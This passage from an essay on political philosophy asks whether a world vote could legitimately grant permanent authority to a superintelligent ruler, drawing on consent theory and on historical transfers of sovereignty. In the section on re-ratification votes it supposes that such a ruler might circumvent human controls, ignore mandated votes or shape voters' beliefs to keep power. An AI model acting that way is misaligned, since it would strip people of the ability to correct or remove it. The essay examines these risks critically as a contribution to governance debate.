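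Madison also thought that the dead have some claims on the living. They improved the land and paid for wars that kept later generations free, so those who benefit should share the cost. Supporters of the charter could make the same argument for a ruler that had eradicated malaria. But Madison added that later generations should not owe more than they received. A war debt is a fixed sum that people can finish paying, while a duty to obey the ruler forever has no such limit.

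Madison's deepest objection is that consent theory fails without tacit consent. Like Rousseau, he thought that majority rule needs an earlier unanimous agreement. Unless silence can count as consent, each person who comes of age would have to join that agreement expressly. Madison therefore accepted silence as consent. The political theorist Jacob Levy, in a comment on Bertram's *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?* (2004), takes the same problem as a reason to doubt either consent theory or the legitimacy of any state.

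The political philosopher Michael Otsuka tries to keep both. He defends periodic votes in the last chapter of *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), which was inspired by Locke, as he says in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian* (2006). He doubts that such votes would cause the chaos Madison feared. According to Agmon, he points out that the parliaments of Britain and Israel can change their basic laws by a simple majority but seldom make major reforms.

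Otsuka accepts that Jefferson's scheme leaves out people who have just come of age. Someone who turns eighteen the day after a vote could wait 19 years for the next one, and Agmon calls such people the "lost generation". Otsuka's solution is a world in which staying in a country really would show consent. Wealth would be equal enough that everyone could move, there would be many different societies to choose from, and an international body would settle their borders and disputes.

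A superintelligence that ruled the whole planet would remove the choice between societies, though it could perhaps serve as Otsuka's international body and leave thousands of societies to govern themselves. A woman who chose to live in one of them might consent to its laws by doing so, but she would not have consented to the international body, because she could not move out of its reach.

Agmon argues that periodic votes cannot make a state legitimate by consent, because they leave out the lost generation and everyone who rejects majority rule. He compares two states of 100 people, one in which nobody has consented and another in which 50 have. On a strict view, both are equally illegitimate, since each rules somebody without consent. If violations are counted instead, the second state is better because it wrongs 50 people rather than 100. A world that could vote its ruler out could also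 correct a mistake, even if the vote did not supply everyone's consent. Agmon's two states need not have that protection.

### When the yes voters become a minority

Jefferson's calculation covered every adult in his imaginary society, but the charter starts with yes votes from only 56% of adults. Each year 130 million people turn eighteen and roughly 57 million adults die, so the adult population grows by about 73 million. If yes voters die at the average rate, they lose about 32 million a year. A little over five years after the vote, they would be a minority, with about 3.1 billion left among 6.3 billion adults.

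| Group | Share of adults on polling day | When it becomes a minority of living adults |
|---|---|---|
| People who voted yes | 56% | After about 5 years |
| Everybody who voted | 70% | After about 15 years |
| Every adult alive that day | 100% | After about 29 years |

The longer estimates depend on population projections. *World*, a page of population statistics, lists a projection of 9.66 billion people in 2050, with a median age of 37.1. On those figures, people who were adults in 2026 would be about 57% of adults in 2050 and would fall below half around 2055. Inter Press Service reports a projected median age of about 36, which would make that date about a year earlier. The five-year estimate barely depends on the projections because it uses present births and deaths, but it would change if yes voters were unusually old or young.

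Even a ruler elected in a landslide would soon govern a world in which most adults had never voted for it. Otsuka's 20-year interval, an update of Jefferson's figure, would be far too long for a ruler elected by a narrow majority.

### Designing a re-ratification vote

A re-ratification is a scheduled vote on whether to continue an existing grant of authority. Its designers would have to decide how often to hold it, how much support the ruler needs, what happens if the ruler loses, and who tells voters how the ruler has performed.

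The interval between votes is a compromise between giving new adults a say and avoiding the disruption of frequent votes. With 20 years between votes, about 2.6 billion people would come of age without a say, and some would be 38 before they could vote. With four years, the first figure falls to about half a billion. Agmon objects that more frequent votes bring more turmoil and make long projects harder to start. A reasonable schedule would hold the first vote after five years, when the yes voters are about to lose their majority, and later votes every ten years, so that everyone could vote by 28.

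A standing ballot would avoid the wait between votes. Each person would record a vote at eighteen and could change it at any time, and the grant would end if approval stayed below the threshold for, say, a year. The ruler would then be campaigning permanently, which would be dangerous if it were very persuasive.

What happens when neither side reaches the threshold matters more than the threshold itself. People who don't vote help the ruler if the grant continues unless a majority of adults vote against it, but they count against the ruler if the grant lapses unless a majority vote for it. The second rule is closer to Jefferson's. It is also safer if people can vote the ruler back in later, because they could then reverse a mistaken dismissal but might not be able to reverse a mistaken renewal. However, a dismissal that people regret two years later could already have led to deaths. Neither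 rule would give the ruler authority over those who voted no each time.

If people voted to end the ruler's authority, it could not switch itself off at once, because hospitals and power grids would fail. Voters who expected those failures would feel forced to keep it in power. The charter would need to return powers to human institutions in a fixed order and by a set date, perhaps starting with courts and police and ending with the control of pathogens. The ruler could stay on as an adviser if people wanted one. Human officials would have to hold whatever physical controls the system's computers depend on, though a ruler that wanted to keep power might get around them.

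Finally, the ruler should not be the only source of information about its own performance. Human statisticians would need to keep their own records of deaths, prisoners and incomes, and compare them with records from a few regions governed without it. Human officials would also write the ballot question and count the votes. A ruler with final authority could change any of these arrangements, so they would have to be beyond its power from the start, which the charter as written does not allow.

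### What happened when American states asked

Fourteen U.S. states have a mild version of Jefferson's idea. Their constitutions require officials to ask voters, every 10 to 20 years, whether to hold a convention that could rewrite the state constitution. No scheduled vote has led to a convention since Rhode Island voters approved one in 1984.

Michigan asks its voters every 16 years whether to hold a constitutional convention. According to Michigan Public's *Proposal 1 for constitutional convention fails in Michigan* (2026), they have said no every time since the state adopted its present constitution in 1963. They rejected the proposal again on 3 November 2026. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reports that 75.6% had voted no with 16% of the votes counted. A yes vote would have led to a convention of 148 elected delegates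 in 2027, and voters would then have had to approve any changes. A no vote leaves the existing constitution in place, according to CBS News' *Michigan Proposal 1 asks whether voters want a state constitutional convention* (2026).

The results give Otsuka some support, because scheduled votes have not brought the instability that Madison expected. But Michigan's constitution does not lapse if voters fail to renew it, so these votes never risk leaving the state without a government. A vote against a convention also does not show that voters approve of their constitution, since some may dislike it but distrust the delegates who would rewrite it, or object to the cost.

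The counting rules and wording of a ballot question can also decide its result. In Hawaii in 1996, about 164,000 people voted for a constitutional convention and 160,000 against. The state supreme court held that about 45,000 blank ballots counted toward the total, so the proposal fell short of a majority. In Maryland in 2010, 54% of those who answered the question said yes, but the proposal failed because the constitution required a majority of everyone voting in the election. In 1970, Alaskans narrowly approved a convention on a ballot whose wording suggested that the constitution required one. A court ordered another vote with neutral wording, and in 1972 voters rejected a convention by almost two to one.

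Oklahoma's constitution requires that voters be asked at least every twenty years whether to hold a constitutional convention. The legislature last asked them in 1970. The next vote was due by 1990, and no one has made the legislature hold it. If state officials can ignore such a duty for more than thirty years, a superintelligent ruler with final authority could presumably ignore a similar one.

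### Voters who grew up under the ruler

Suppose the ruler holds the votes on time, under fair rules, and wins each one easily. By the third or fourth vote, many voters would have gone to schools it ran and learned their history from it. They might approve of it only because it had taught them to.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. A king cannot prove his right to rule by pointing to subjects who believe in it because his priests have told them nothing else. Williams thought people could test for this by asking whether they would still hold a belief once they understood how they had come to hold it.

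All governments shape their citizens to some extent. The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that Germans who had lived in the communist East were much more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for people. They estimated that the difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear. Norwegian schools teach children to value democracy, and few people think this makes Norwegian elections worthless. Ana could add that Ben's attachment to self-government came from growing up in a state that praised it.

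But a Norwegian child also learns from her parents, newspapers, churches and foreign films, and those influences compete with one another. Many of the adults who teach her want to replace the government. A superintelligent ruler might shape almost everything a child read. Even if it never tried to win her support, she might come to see lawmaking by humans as people now see trial by ordeal, because she had never known anyone who took part in it.

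As possible remedies, the ruler could stay out of schools and news, and human communities that it did not govern could bring up children who knew another way of life. Publishing how the ruler had influenced education would also let voters apply Williams's test to themselves. But outside information is not always enough. The political scientists Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with their regime than those who couldn't, probably because the programs entertained them.

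How well a vote shows informed consent depends on when it is held. At the first vote, after five years, nearly every voter would remember living under human governments but would know little about how the ruler behaves over time. After 29 years, most voters would know the ruler well, but half would have come of age under it. A vote after ten or fifteen years would probably be the best evidence, and later approval would count for less even if the majority grew.

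### People who exist because of the ruler

Supporters might say that future generations will be glad of the handover, whatever people think now. Such claims face what the British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called the non-identity problem. Each person comes from one particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a child a month later, a different child would have been born. A handover would change where people lived, whom they met and when they had children. After a century or two, probably nobody alive would have existed without it.

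Suppose Ana's great-great-granddaughter, born under the ruler, says she is glad that people voted for the charter. She may mean only that she is glad to be alive. Many people living today would never have been born without the Second World War, and they can be glad they exist without approving of the war. Almost any government, even a bad one, could expect the same gratitude if it gave its subjects lives worth living, so her gratitude does little to show that the handover was right.

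The problem also weakens an objection to the charter. Without the charter, the great-great-granddaughter would never have existed. So if she has a good life, opponents cannot say the charter harmed her in the ordinary sense of making her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

They can still say it wronged her. In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it to a rich man as a slave. Without the payment they would have had no child. Most people think the parents have wronged the slave even if his life is worth living, because he is entitled to his freedom. They also think that paying for his existence gives the owner no right to keep him. If every adult is entitled to a share in government, Ana's great-great-granddaughter could claim hers from the ruler in the same way, even though she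 owes her existence to the ruler.

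## Votes and treaties that transferred sovereignty

Kings, presidents and colonial governments have asked people to give up self-government and then treated the answer as proof of consent. They faced the same practical questions that the organizers of a world vote would face, such as who may answer and what happens to people who refuse, though none of them proposed a ruler like the one in the charter. The table lists some well-known cases. Historians have studied several of them because they went wrong, so less-studied transfers may have gone better.

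| Transfer | Who asked | Who could answer | Official result | What happened to opponents | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1660–65 | King Frederick III | Representatives of nobles, clergy and townspeople, but not peasants | Oath of allegiance in 1660; most representatives signed an act in 1661 | The king locked the nobles inside Copenhagen until they gave way | Yes, in 1848–49, when a later king gave up absolute power |
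| New Zealand, 1840 | The British Crown | Māori chiefs | More than 500 signed | Britain claimed the whole country, including the lands of chiefs who refused | No |
| France, December 1851 | President Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte | Men over 21 | 92% yes | The government arrested about 26,000 people and sent nearly 10,000 to Algeria | Yes, in 1870, after defeat by Prussia |
| France, November 1852 | The same man, seeking to become emperor | Men over 21 | 97% yes | Leading critics were in exile and the press was under censorship | Yes, in 1870 |
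| Germany, March 1933 | Hitler's cabinet | The 538 Reichstag deputies who attended, out of 647 | 444 to 94 | Communist deputies were in jail or hiding; every other party was gone by July | Yes, in 1945, by the Allies |
| Austria, April 1938 | Hitler's government | Adults, except Jews and many political opponents | 99.73% yes | Police arrested tens of thousands | Yes, in 1945, after Germany's defeat |
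| Newfoundland, July 1948 | The British government | Adult men and women | About 52% to 48% | They campaigned freely and later sat in the legislature | No |

A huge majority is weak evidence of consent. The narrowest result in the table comes from Newfoundland, where opponents could campaign openly, and the most lopsided from occupied Austria. Officials have also invented votes. In 1800 Napoleon Bonaparte's government announced that 3,011,007 Frenchmen had approved his new constitution and 1,562 had rejected it. The historian Claude Langlois showed in 1972 that only about 1.55 million had voted yes.

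### Taking power before asking

Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew, won the French presidency in 1848, but the constitution barred him from a second consecutive term. On 2 December 1851 he sent troops into Paris and dissolved the National Assembly. Eighteen days later he asked voters to approve his continued authority and let him write a new constitution. He promised to hand power to a new assembly if he lost. But the authorities printed only yes ballots, so a man who wanted to vote no had to supply his own.

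Austria's chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, called a vote on independence for 13 March 1938, but Hitler forced him to cancel it. German troops crossed the border on 12 March, and new laws made Austria part of Germany the next day. Austrians did not vote on the union until April. The ballot paper had a large circle for yes and a small one for no, and the question also asked voters to approve Hitler's list of candidates. Many Austrians had welcomed the troops, and a fair vote might also have approved the union. We can't tell from the official result, because it counts people who voted yes out of fear along with those who wanted the union.

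Rulers who already have power can still use such votes to tell officials, soldiers and foreign governments that anyone who resists them is resisting the people. Frederick III of Denmark went further. His secretaries drafted an act in the nobles' name, declaring that they were giving him absolute power "unforced" (Gottschalck 2025, *The Image of Crisis in the Danish Sovereignty Act (1661)*). Three months earlier, he had locked the city gates and put the army on alert until the nobles accepted his demands.

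Whether a refusal would have taken effect is a better test of consent than whether the vote came before the transfer of power. The Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act before the act gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without parliament, yet few people would call the result free. Newfoundland voted after fourteen years under an unelected government, and its result is the most credible in the table. If Newfoundlanders had voted the other way in July 1948, they would have got their own parliament back.

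The Enabling Act fails this test because the Catholic Centre Party could not have blocked it by voting no. The act needed the votes of two-thirds of the deputies present, and the party's 73 deputies voted yes. If they had voted no with all 647 deputies attending, and the missing communists and social democrats had also opposed the bill, it would have received 371 votes, or 57%, and failed. But 109 deputies were absent, most of them because of arrests or the threat of arrest, so 371 votes would have been 69% of those cast, enough to pass. The Centre Party's deputies also had to walk past Hitler's stormtroopers to reach their seats.

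The world vote could fail the same test even if nobody intimidated voters. If the superintelligence already ran the power grids and hospitals, and people no longer knew how to run them, a no vote would leave it in control of essential services. Before the vote, the organizers would need to show that human institutions could carry out a refusal.

### Agreements that grew after people made them

Before 1660 Danish kings were elected and had to sign a charter guaranteeing the nobles' privileges. By that year, war with Sweden had just cost the kingdom a third of its land, and Frederick III, who had stayed in Copenhagen through the siege, was very popular. At a meeting in the capital, the clergy and townspeople, who resented the nobles' exemption from tax, offered to make the crown hereditary, and the nobles gave way under pressure. According to Aarhus University, the meeting also dissolved the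 nobles' council, which had shared power with the king.

The representatives went home expecting a hereditary king who would still share power with them, as in Sweden. In January 1661 royal messengers brought them a document to sign. It confirmed the hereditary crown but also gave the king "absolute government", which nobody had agreed to in October. Most of them signed. Gottschalck attributes this to a political vacuum that left them no choice, since the king had the army and they were still hoping for the privileges he had promised. Nobody asked the peasants, who were about 80% of the population.

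The Royal Law of 1665 then made the arrangement permanent, "for a thousand generations". *The Royal Statutes*, a page by the Danish royal collection (Kongernes Samling), lists the king's three duties under the law: to worship God in the Lutheran way, keep the kingdom undivided and never diminish his own power. The official justification for his rule had also changed. The act of 1661 mainly justified his power as a reward for saving the country, while the law of 1665 credited God. Gottschalck suggests that one reason was the king's falling popularity, which made it risky to rest his power entirely on the people's wishes.

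The English text of New Zealand's Treaty of Waitangi gave the British Crown more power than the Māori text, which almost all the chiefs signed. The English text gave the Crown "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty". The Māori text used *kawanatanga*, a word built from the English "governor" that means something like governorship, and promised the chiefs *tino rangatiratanga*, their full chiefly authority.

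The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown, examined the first signings of the Treaty of Waitangi, by between 113 and 116 chiefs in the far north. Its *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) concludes that these chiefs agreed to share power but did not give up the right to make law for their own people. The British representative, William Hobson, and his agents had told them that Britain would gain the power to control British subjects and so protect Māori. The chiefs asked for assurances that the Governor would be their equal and not above them. Britain meant to acquire the right to make law for Māori, but it was responsible for making that clear because it drafted and explained the treaty.

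The finding is controversial. Earlier Tribunal reports said that Māori did cede sovereignty, as the NZ Herald notes, and the 2014 report covers only the northern signings of February 1840. But the rule it applies is fair to both sides. When one party writes the terms and knows far more about them, the agreement means what the other party reasonably understood it to mean. A superintelligence would write and explain its charter to people who understood far less than it did. Under this rule, if Ana had reasonably taken "authority" to mean better hospitals and fewer wars, she would have agreed only to that. Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the whole country in May 1840, while his agents were still collecting signatures. Hōne Heke, the first chief to sign at Waitangi, was at war with the British five years later.

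The Enabling Act shows how little written limits can do. It protected the president's powers, and the Reichstag and the Reichsrat (the upper house) as institutions, from the cabinet's laws. Hitler's government abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934. When President Hindenburg died that August, Hitler took over his powers and held a referendum on the change seventeen days later, with 90% officially in favour. The act was also due to expire in 1937 unless renewed, a limit much like the re-ratification votes that might constrain a superintelligent ruler. By then every deputy had been chosen from a single Nazi-approved list, and the Reichstag renewed the act.

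These cases count against starting with a narrow charter, which would otherwise answer many objections to the world vote. A narrow charter works only if someone other than the ruler can enforce its limits. The Danish nobles, the Māori chiefs and the German deputies all agreed to give up less power than their rulers eventually took, and none kept the means to prevent it.

### Newfoundland's two referendums

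In 1934 an unelected Commission took over the government of Newfoundland, a bankrupt self-governing dominion on the Atlantic coast of North America. Newfoundland's legislature had asked Britain to suspend self-government, and Britain promised to restore it once the country could support itself and its people asked for it. This is probably the closest precedent in the table for a handover, because an elected parliament gave up its power to a government it hoped would manage better.

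In 1946 Newfoundland voters elected a National Convention to recommend choices for a referendum. The Convention voted 29 to 16 against including union with Canada, but the British government put the option on the ballot anyway. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The 1948 Referendums* reports that this surprised opponents of union, who had not expected Britain to disregard the Convention's recommendations. They had some reason to object, because an outside power had overruled the people's elected delegates. But without the change, voters could not have chosen the option that most of them eventually preferred.

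In Newfoundland's first referendum, on 3 June 1948, 44.6% voted to restore self-government, 41.1% to join Canada and 14.3% to keep the unelected Commission that had governed for fourteen years. No option had a majority, so Britain dropped the Commission from the ballot and held a second vote on 22 July. Joining Canada won with 78,451 votes. Figures given to the UK Parliament that year put this at 52% of the votes cast but only 44.5% of registered voters, so the proposal would have failed if it had needed support from half the register.

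The vote also split by region. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador reports that 66% of voters on the Avalon Peninsula, which contains the capital, St. John's, chose self-government. In the other districts, 70% voted for Canada. Most voters on the peninsula therefore joined a country they had voted against joining.

| Condition of valid consent | How Newfoundland's vote did |
|---|---|
| Everyone affected could answer | Nearly met for adults; children had no vote |
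| They knew what they were agreeing to | Partly met, since Canada had published an offer but the two sides negotiated the final terms after the vote |
| They were free to refuse | Met, since both sides campaigned and a refusal would have restored self-government |
| Each person agreed | Not met, since 48% of voters refused |
| They could change their minds | Not settled in 1948 |

Even a vote run this well does not supply the losers' consent.

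### The international standard for a free choice

Most of these transfers took place before international law had any detailed standard for judging them. In 1960 the UN General Assembly adopted one for colonies, *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation*, better known as Resolution 1541. It sets out when a colonial power may stop reporting to the UN on a territory because its people now govern themselves. They can achieve self-government by becoming independent, associating freely with an independent state or integrating with one.

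Integration has the strictest conditions. The territory must already have free political institutions, so that its people can make a responsible choice. They must act "with full knowledge of the change in their status" and express their wishes through an informed, democratic and impartial process in which all adults can vote. The UN may supervise this process. Free association also requires a free and informed choice, but the people remain free to change their status later.

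Newfoundland would have met most of these conditions, though it had no free political institutions of its own in the years before the vote, and one of the parties chose the options on the ballot. Austria would have failed nearly all of them.

Even if a perfectly run world vote met the conditions about voting, the charter would fit none of the three outcomes. It is not independence, and it is not free association because people could not change their status afterwards. Integration comes closest, but Resolution 1541 requires that the people who join have the same rights as everyone else in the state, including equal opportunities for representation at every level of the legislature, the executive and the courts. Under the charter, nobody would have any representation. Excluding everyone equally would not satisfy the resolution, because it requires equal rights to take part in government. The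 drafters evidently thought that people should still govern themselves after making a free choice.

The resolution does not bind a future world assembly, because the General Assembly wrote it for colonies and its resolutions are generally recommendations. But the principle behind it has more authority. *Western Sahara* (1975), an International Court of Justice advisory opinion on a Spanish colony claimed by both Morocco and Mauritania, defines self-determination as "the need to pay regard to the freely expressed will of peoples". Spain had claimed the coast in 1884 on the basis of documents signed by local chiefs. The Court accepted that the tribes had chiefs who could represent them, and that European states of the time usually acquired such lands by agreement with local rulers. It nevertheless took for granted that the people living there in 1975 had a right to decide their own future,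 and found that the territory's old ties to Morocco and Mauritania did not affect that right. On this view, which is close to Jefferson's, a founding agreement does not settle the matter for later generations.

The Court noted that the General Assembly had sometimes decided a territory's future without consulting its inhabitants, either because it thought they were not a "people" entitled to self-determination or because it was convinced that special circumstances made a consultation totally unnecessary. Supporters of the charter could not use the second reason, because 0.8 billion people had voted no. The first raises a problem for them because the right belongs to peoples, and the world contains thousands of them. If Norwegians rejected the charter, a majority made up of Indians, Brazilians and Americans could not exercise that right for them, any more than Spain's voters could have decided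 the future of Western Sahara.

The standard is also hard to enforce. From 1966 to 1973 the General Assembly repeatedly called for a referendum in Western Sahara, but in 1974 it asked the Court for an opinion and urged Spain to postpone the referendum Spain was planning. Weeks after the Court gave its opinion, Morocco sent some 350,000 civilians across the border, and fifty years later no referendum had taken place.

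### Whether later acceptance can repair a bad start

Newfoundland joined Canada on 31 March 1949, and within a few decades most of its people took the union for granted. Supporters of the charter could admit that the world vote fell short of valid consent but predict that people would similarly come to accept the ruler after living under it.

The law recognizes consent given after the fact, called ratification. Suppose Ana's brother sells her car without asking her. If she learns of the sale while she can still undo it and decides to keep the money, she has ratified it, and the sale is as valid as if she had authorized it in advance. If she learns of it only after the car has been taken abroad and can't be recovered, keeping the money may just mean making the best of a loss. She also ratifies the sale only for herself, so if Ben owned half the car, he can still object.

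Newfoundland does fairly well by this standard. Two months after the union, the Liberals under Joey Smallwood, who had led the campaign for Canada, won 65.6% of the vote and 22 of the 28 seats in the provincial legislature. Turnout was 95.6%. The voters were choosing a provincial government and could not undo the union, so the election shows only that most of them were willing to work within it. In 1998, Canada's Supreme Court held, in a case about Quebec, that the rest of the country would have to negotiate if a clear majority in a province voted to leave on a clear question. Newfoundland has not held such a vote since, which is better evidence that its people accept the union.

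Denmark's absolute monarchy lasted 188 years, but the Royal Law gave subjects no way to reject it, so their obedience is not clear evidence that they accepted it. They may have obeyed out of loyalty, resignation or fear. In France, 83% of voters approved the emperor's liberal reforms in May 1870, after almost two decades of his rule. That September the Prussians captured him at Sedan and a crowd in Paris proclaimed a republic. Hardly anyone fought to save the Empire, so either its support was shallow or the votes had never measured it.

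The Treaty of Waitangi is a harder case. The Waitangi Tribunal found that the northern chiefs did not knowingly give up sovereignty in 1840, but it did not say how the Crown acquired the sovereignty it exercises today. Māori have voted in New Zealand's elections and used its courts for more than a century, but they could hardly have refused without giving up all influence over the state that governed them. Bringing a claim against the Crown is also weak evidence of fully accepting its authority. Te Ao Māori News (2025) describes a second report in the northern claimants' case, which recommends that the law recognize *tino rangatiratanga* alongside existing government. The recommendations are not binding.

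In 2024 one of New Zealand's governing parties introduced a bill to define the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi and put the definition to a national referendum. Parliament rejected it in April 2025, by 112 votes to 11. Māori are less than a fifth of the population, so a referendum would have let the majority decide what the Crown had promised Māori. The charter's supporters would similarly let the majority decide for Ben if they counted general contentment as his acceptance.

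Later acceptance can therefore make a government's rule legitimate from that point on, at least over the people who accept it. It cannot make the original transfer right, and it comes too late for those who died under a ruler they had refused. A stricter theory, on which a government that began wrongly could never become legitimate, would condemn nearly every existing state, since few began with a vote as fair as Newfoundland's. But acceptance makes a government legitimate only if people know what happened, are no longer under the original pressure and could still reject the ruler. Under the charter, people could not reject the ruler, so their later acceptance could not give it authority.

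### How the transfers ended

Some of the worst abuses in these cases might not recur. Frederick III, Louis-Napoléon and Hitler wanted power for themselves, whereas a benevolent superintelligence would not want to lock gates or fabricate votes. It could also run a cleaner referendum than any human government has. But people would still organize the world vote, and the company or government that expected to benefit from the charter might behave as earlier sponsors did. Voters might have some reason to think well of the superintelligence, as Frederick III's subjects did of him, but they could not rely on its benevolence because they would not know that it was benevolent.

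Of the regimes in the table that fell, those in France, Germany and Austria fell to foreign armies, and no vote removed any of them. A superintelligent ruler of the whole planet would have no foreign enemies, so invasion, the most reliable remedy in the historical record, would be unavailable.

Denmark's absolute monarchy ended peacefully, in large part because Christian VIII died in January 1848. His successor, Frederick VII, had been king for two months when a crowd marched on the palace, encouraged by revolutions elsewhere in Europe. He gave up absolute power, although the Royal Law forbade it. Each succession gave Danes a new king who might think differently from the last, whereas a superintelligence need not die or be replaced. Human rulers also depended on people who could refuse to help. Louis-Napoléon's coup would have failed if the army had stayed in its barracks, but a ruler whose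 police and soldiers were machines would not face that risk.

Only the Commission that governed Newfoundland from 1934 lost power through a vote. Britain had promised that the Commission's rule would be temporary, and after the Second World War it had good reasons to keep the promise, since it was short of money, was winding down its empire, and gained little from governing about 320,000 people across an ocean. A superintelligent ruler that had made the same promise might have no other reason to leave.

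## Whether "they would have agreed" is enough

Frederick III and Louis-Napoléon at least claimed that people had agreed to their rule. Supporters of a superintelligent ruler could make the weaker claim that people would have agreed if asked in the right conditions. No referendum can disprove this appeal to hypothetical consent, which has four parts.

1. A population whose agreement is supposed to matter. It may be the actual people the ruler would govern, or stand-ins such as "any rational adult".
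2. A choice situation, meaning what those people know, what they want and which options they have.
3. A prediction that in this situation they would accept the ruler.
4. A principle that turns the predicted agreement into authority over actual people.

Suppose a man weeds a stranger's garden while she is out, then demands $25, saying she would have agreed to that price if he had asked. Stark (2000) uses this example in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, although she thinks hypothetical consent has other uses. Even if the man's prediction is correct, he has no right to the money, because he lacks the principle described in part four. The charter's supporters need such a principle too, and it has to explain why a correct prediction binds Ben but not the woman.

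The choice of population can also weaken the argument. Simmons distinguishes personal consent from impersonal consent, such as the consent of a person's ancestors or a majority of her fellow citizens. If the population consists of imaginary rational adults, the consent is impersonal and comes from people who do not exist.

### The unconscious patient

A woman arrives at a hospital unconscious and bleeding. The surgeon gives her a transfusion, and almost everybody thinks he is right to do so, because she would have agreed. She cannot answer, so he isn't overruling a decision of hers, and she may die if he waits for her to wake. He has good reason to think she wants to live, and when she wakes, she takes over the decisions about her treatment.

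Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), accepts a case like this one. He says the patient's will was already inclined towards the treatment when the doctor gave it, so the patient lost nothing by not being consulted. The inclination has to be the patient's own. In 1979 an Ontario doctor gave blood to Georgette Malette, who was unconscious after a car crash, although a nurse had found a card in her purse saying she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused transfusions. The treatment may well have saved her life, but the courts awarded her $20,000 in damages.

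The adults who would live under the charter can answer for themselves. The organizers of the world vote have asked them, and 0.8 billion said no. A claim that they would have agreed cannot override that refusal, just as a surgeon whose patient has refused a transfusion cannot use the fact that most patients with the same condition accept one as a reason to go ahead.

Delay would lead to some deaths that the ruler could prevent and human governments can't. But a patient may take a week to think about a risky operation, even if she gets worse every day. The charter also covers many subjects on which people's values differ, while the surgeon relies on a wish to live that nearly everyone shares. Most polling on AI rule, such as the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, suggests that people would not agree to it.

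The charter's authority is permanent, while the surgeon's lasts only until the patient wakes. Having saved her life would not entitle him to choose her job or her children's school.

A closer match would be a hostile AI that shut down hospitals and telephone networks faster than anyone could hold a vote. If a friendly superintelligence could stop the attack within hours, it might reasonably take control of those networks without asking. It would have to return them once people could answer.

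### A contract that nobody signed

Immanuel Kant used hypothetical agreement as a test for lawmakers. In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, he described the original contract as an idea of reason that need not have been a historical event. He held that lawmakers should make only laws that a whole people could agree to, which ruled out giving one class the hereditary rank of rulers. But if a people could agree to a law, Kant thought they should regard it as just, even if they would probably refuse it if asked.

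Kant's test limits what a ruler may do but doesn't explain how anyone came to be the ruler. The charter might fail the test because it reserves the highest office for one being forever, much as Kant's unjust law reserves it for one class. A benevolent ruler would not have reassured Kant, who wrote in the same essay that a government that treats its subjects as a kind father treats young children is the greatest despotism conceivable.

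In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls used hypothetical agreement to find principles of justice for a whole society. He imagined people in an "original position", where they must agree on principles without knowing their own talents, tastes or convictions. They can't bargain for rules that favour the rich, because none of them knows whether he is rich. Rawls argued that they would choose two principles. As Dworkin summarizes them, each person must have the largest political liberty compatible with a like liberty for all, and inequalities must work to the benefit of the worst-off. The charter does badly by the first principle, because it gives everyone the same political liberty, which is none, when they could have more.

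Even if people in the original position would have chosen the charter, Dworkin would deny that this binds anybody, because a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagines owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, before learning on Tuesday that it was valuable. No court could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have accepted that price on Monday. Similarly, Ben might have accepted the ruler during a week when war seemed certain, but if nobody asked him that week, he made no agreement that could bind him.

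Unlike Ben, Rawls's imaginary people also don't know their own convictions, so they might gamble that they could live happily under a machine, while Ben knows that he couldn't. Dworkin says that a choice can be in someone's interest when he is very uncertain but unfair to enforce once he knows more, just as a bet that was sensible before a race may be a bad one after the horse has stumbled.

Dworkin does think that talk of hypothetical agreement can draw attention to other arguments. If poker players discover mid-hand that a card is missing, one of them may say that everybody would have agreed beforehand to throw the hand in. She means that this is obviously the fair solution, and she could have said so without mentioning agreement. The charter's supporters may likewise mean only that the ruler would govern well. If so, they should defend that claim and stop calling it consent.

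### What hypothetical agreement can still do

Stark replies that Dworkin's objection applies only to those who expect hypothetical consent to create obligations. On her account, hypothetical consent justifies political principles by showing that everyone has reason to accept them, but it doesn't oblige anyone to obey or permit a state to use force. She notes that Rawls didn't use it for those purposes either. He based the duty to obey on a separate natural duty to support just institutions "that exist and apply to us".

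An argument from hypothetical consent might show that the charter contained good principles, but its supporters would need another reason to send police to Ben's door. If they relied on Rawls's natural duty of justice, they would have to show that the ruler's institutions apply to Ben. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons imagines an institute that justly serves philosophers and demands dues from all of them. A philosopher who never joined does not owe dues merely because the institute's rules cover him.

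In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) gives hypothetical consent a larger role. He first states Dworkin's worry more exactly. Suppose the ruler has authority because people would agree to its rule, and they would agree because it governs well. Then it has authority because it governs well, and their agreement seems to add nothing.

Enoch answers that we sometimes don't care why a person would agree. An unconscious patient might accept a transfusion because she is afraid of death, because she feels a duty to her family or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible whichever of these was her reason, then what matters is that she would agree. He admits that this answer works less well for claims about what people would accept if they were rational, since asking that may just be asking what good reasons there are. Most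 arguments for the charter would rely on claims of that kind.

He then compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist, whose faith forbids it. The other is terrified of needles and may well see the fear as something to overcome. Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the second patient, and that treating the first is at least more troubling because it would be an "assault on her very self". On his view, hypothetical consent matters when it reflects the commitments a person identifies with.

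Some of the charter's opponents may resemble the patient who fears needles. A man might vote no because machines make him uneasy, and be rather ashamed of his unease. But Ben votes no because he believes people should make their own laws, and Enoch would take that belief as seriously as the Christian Scientist's faith.

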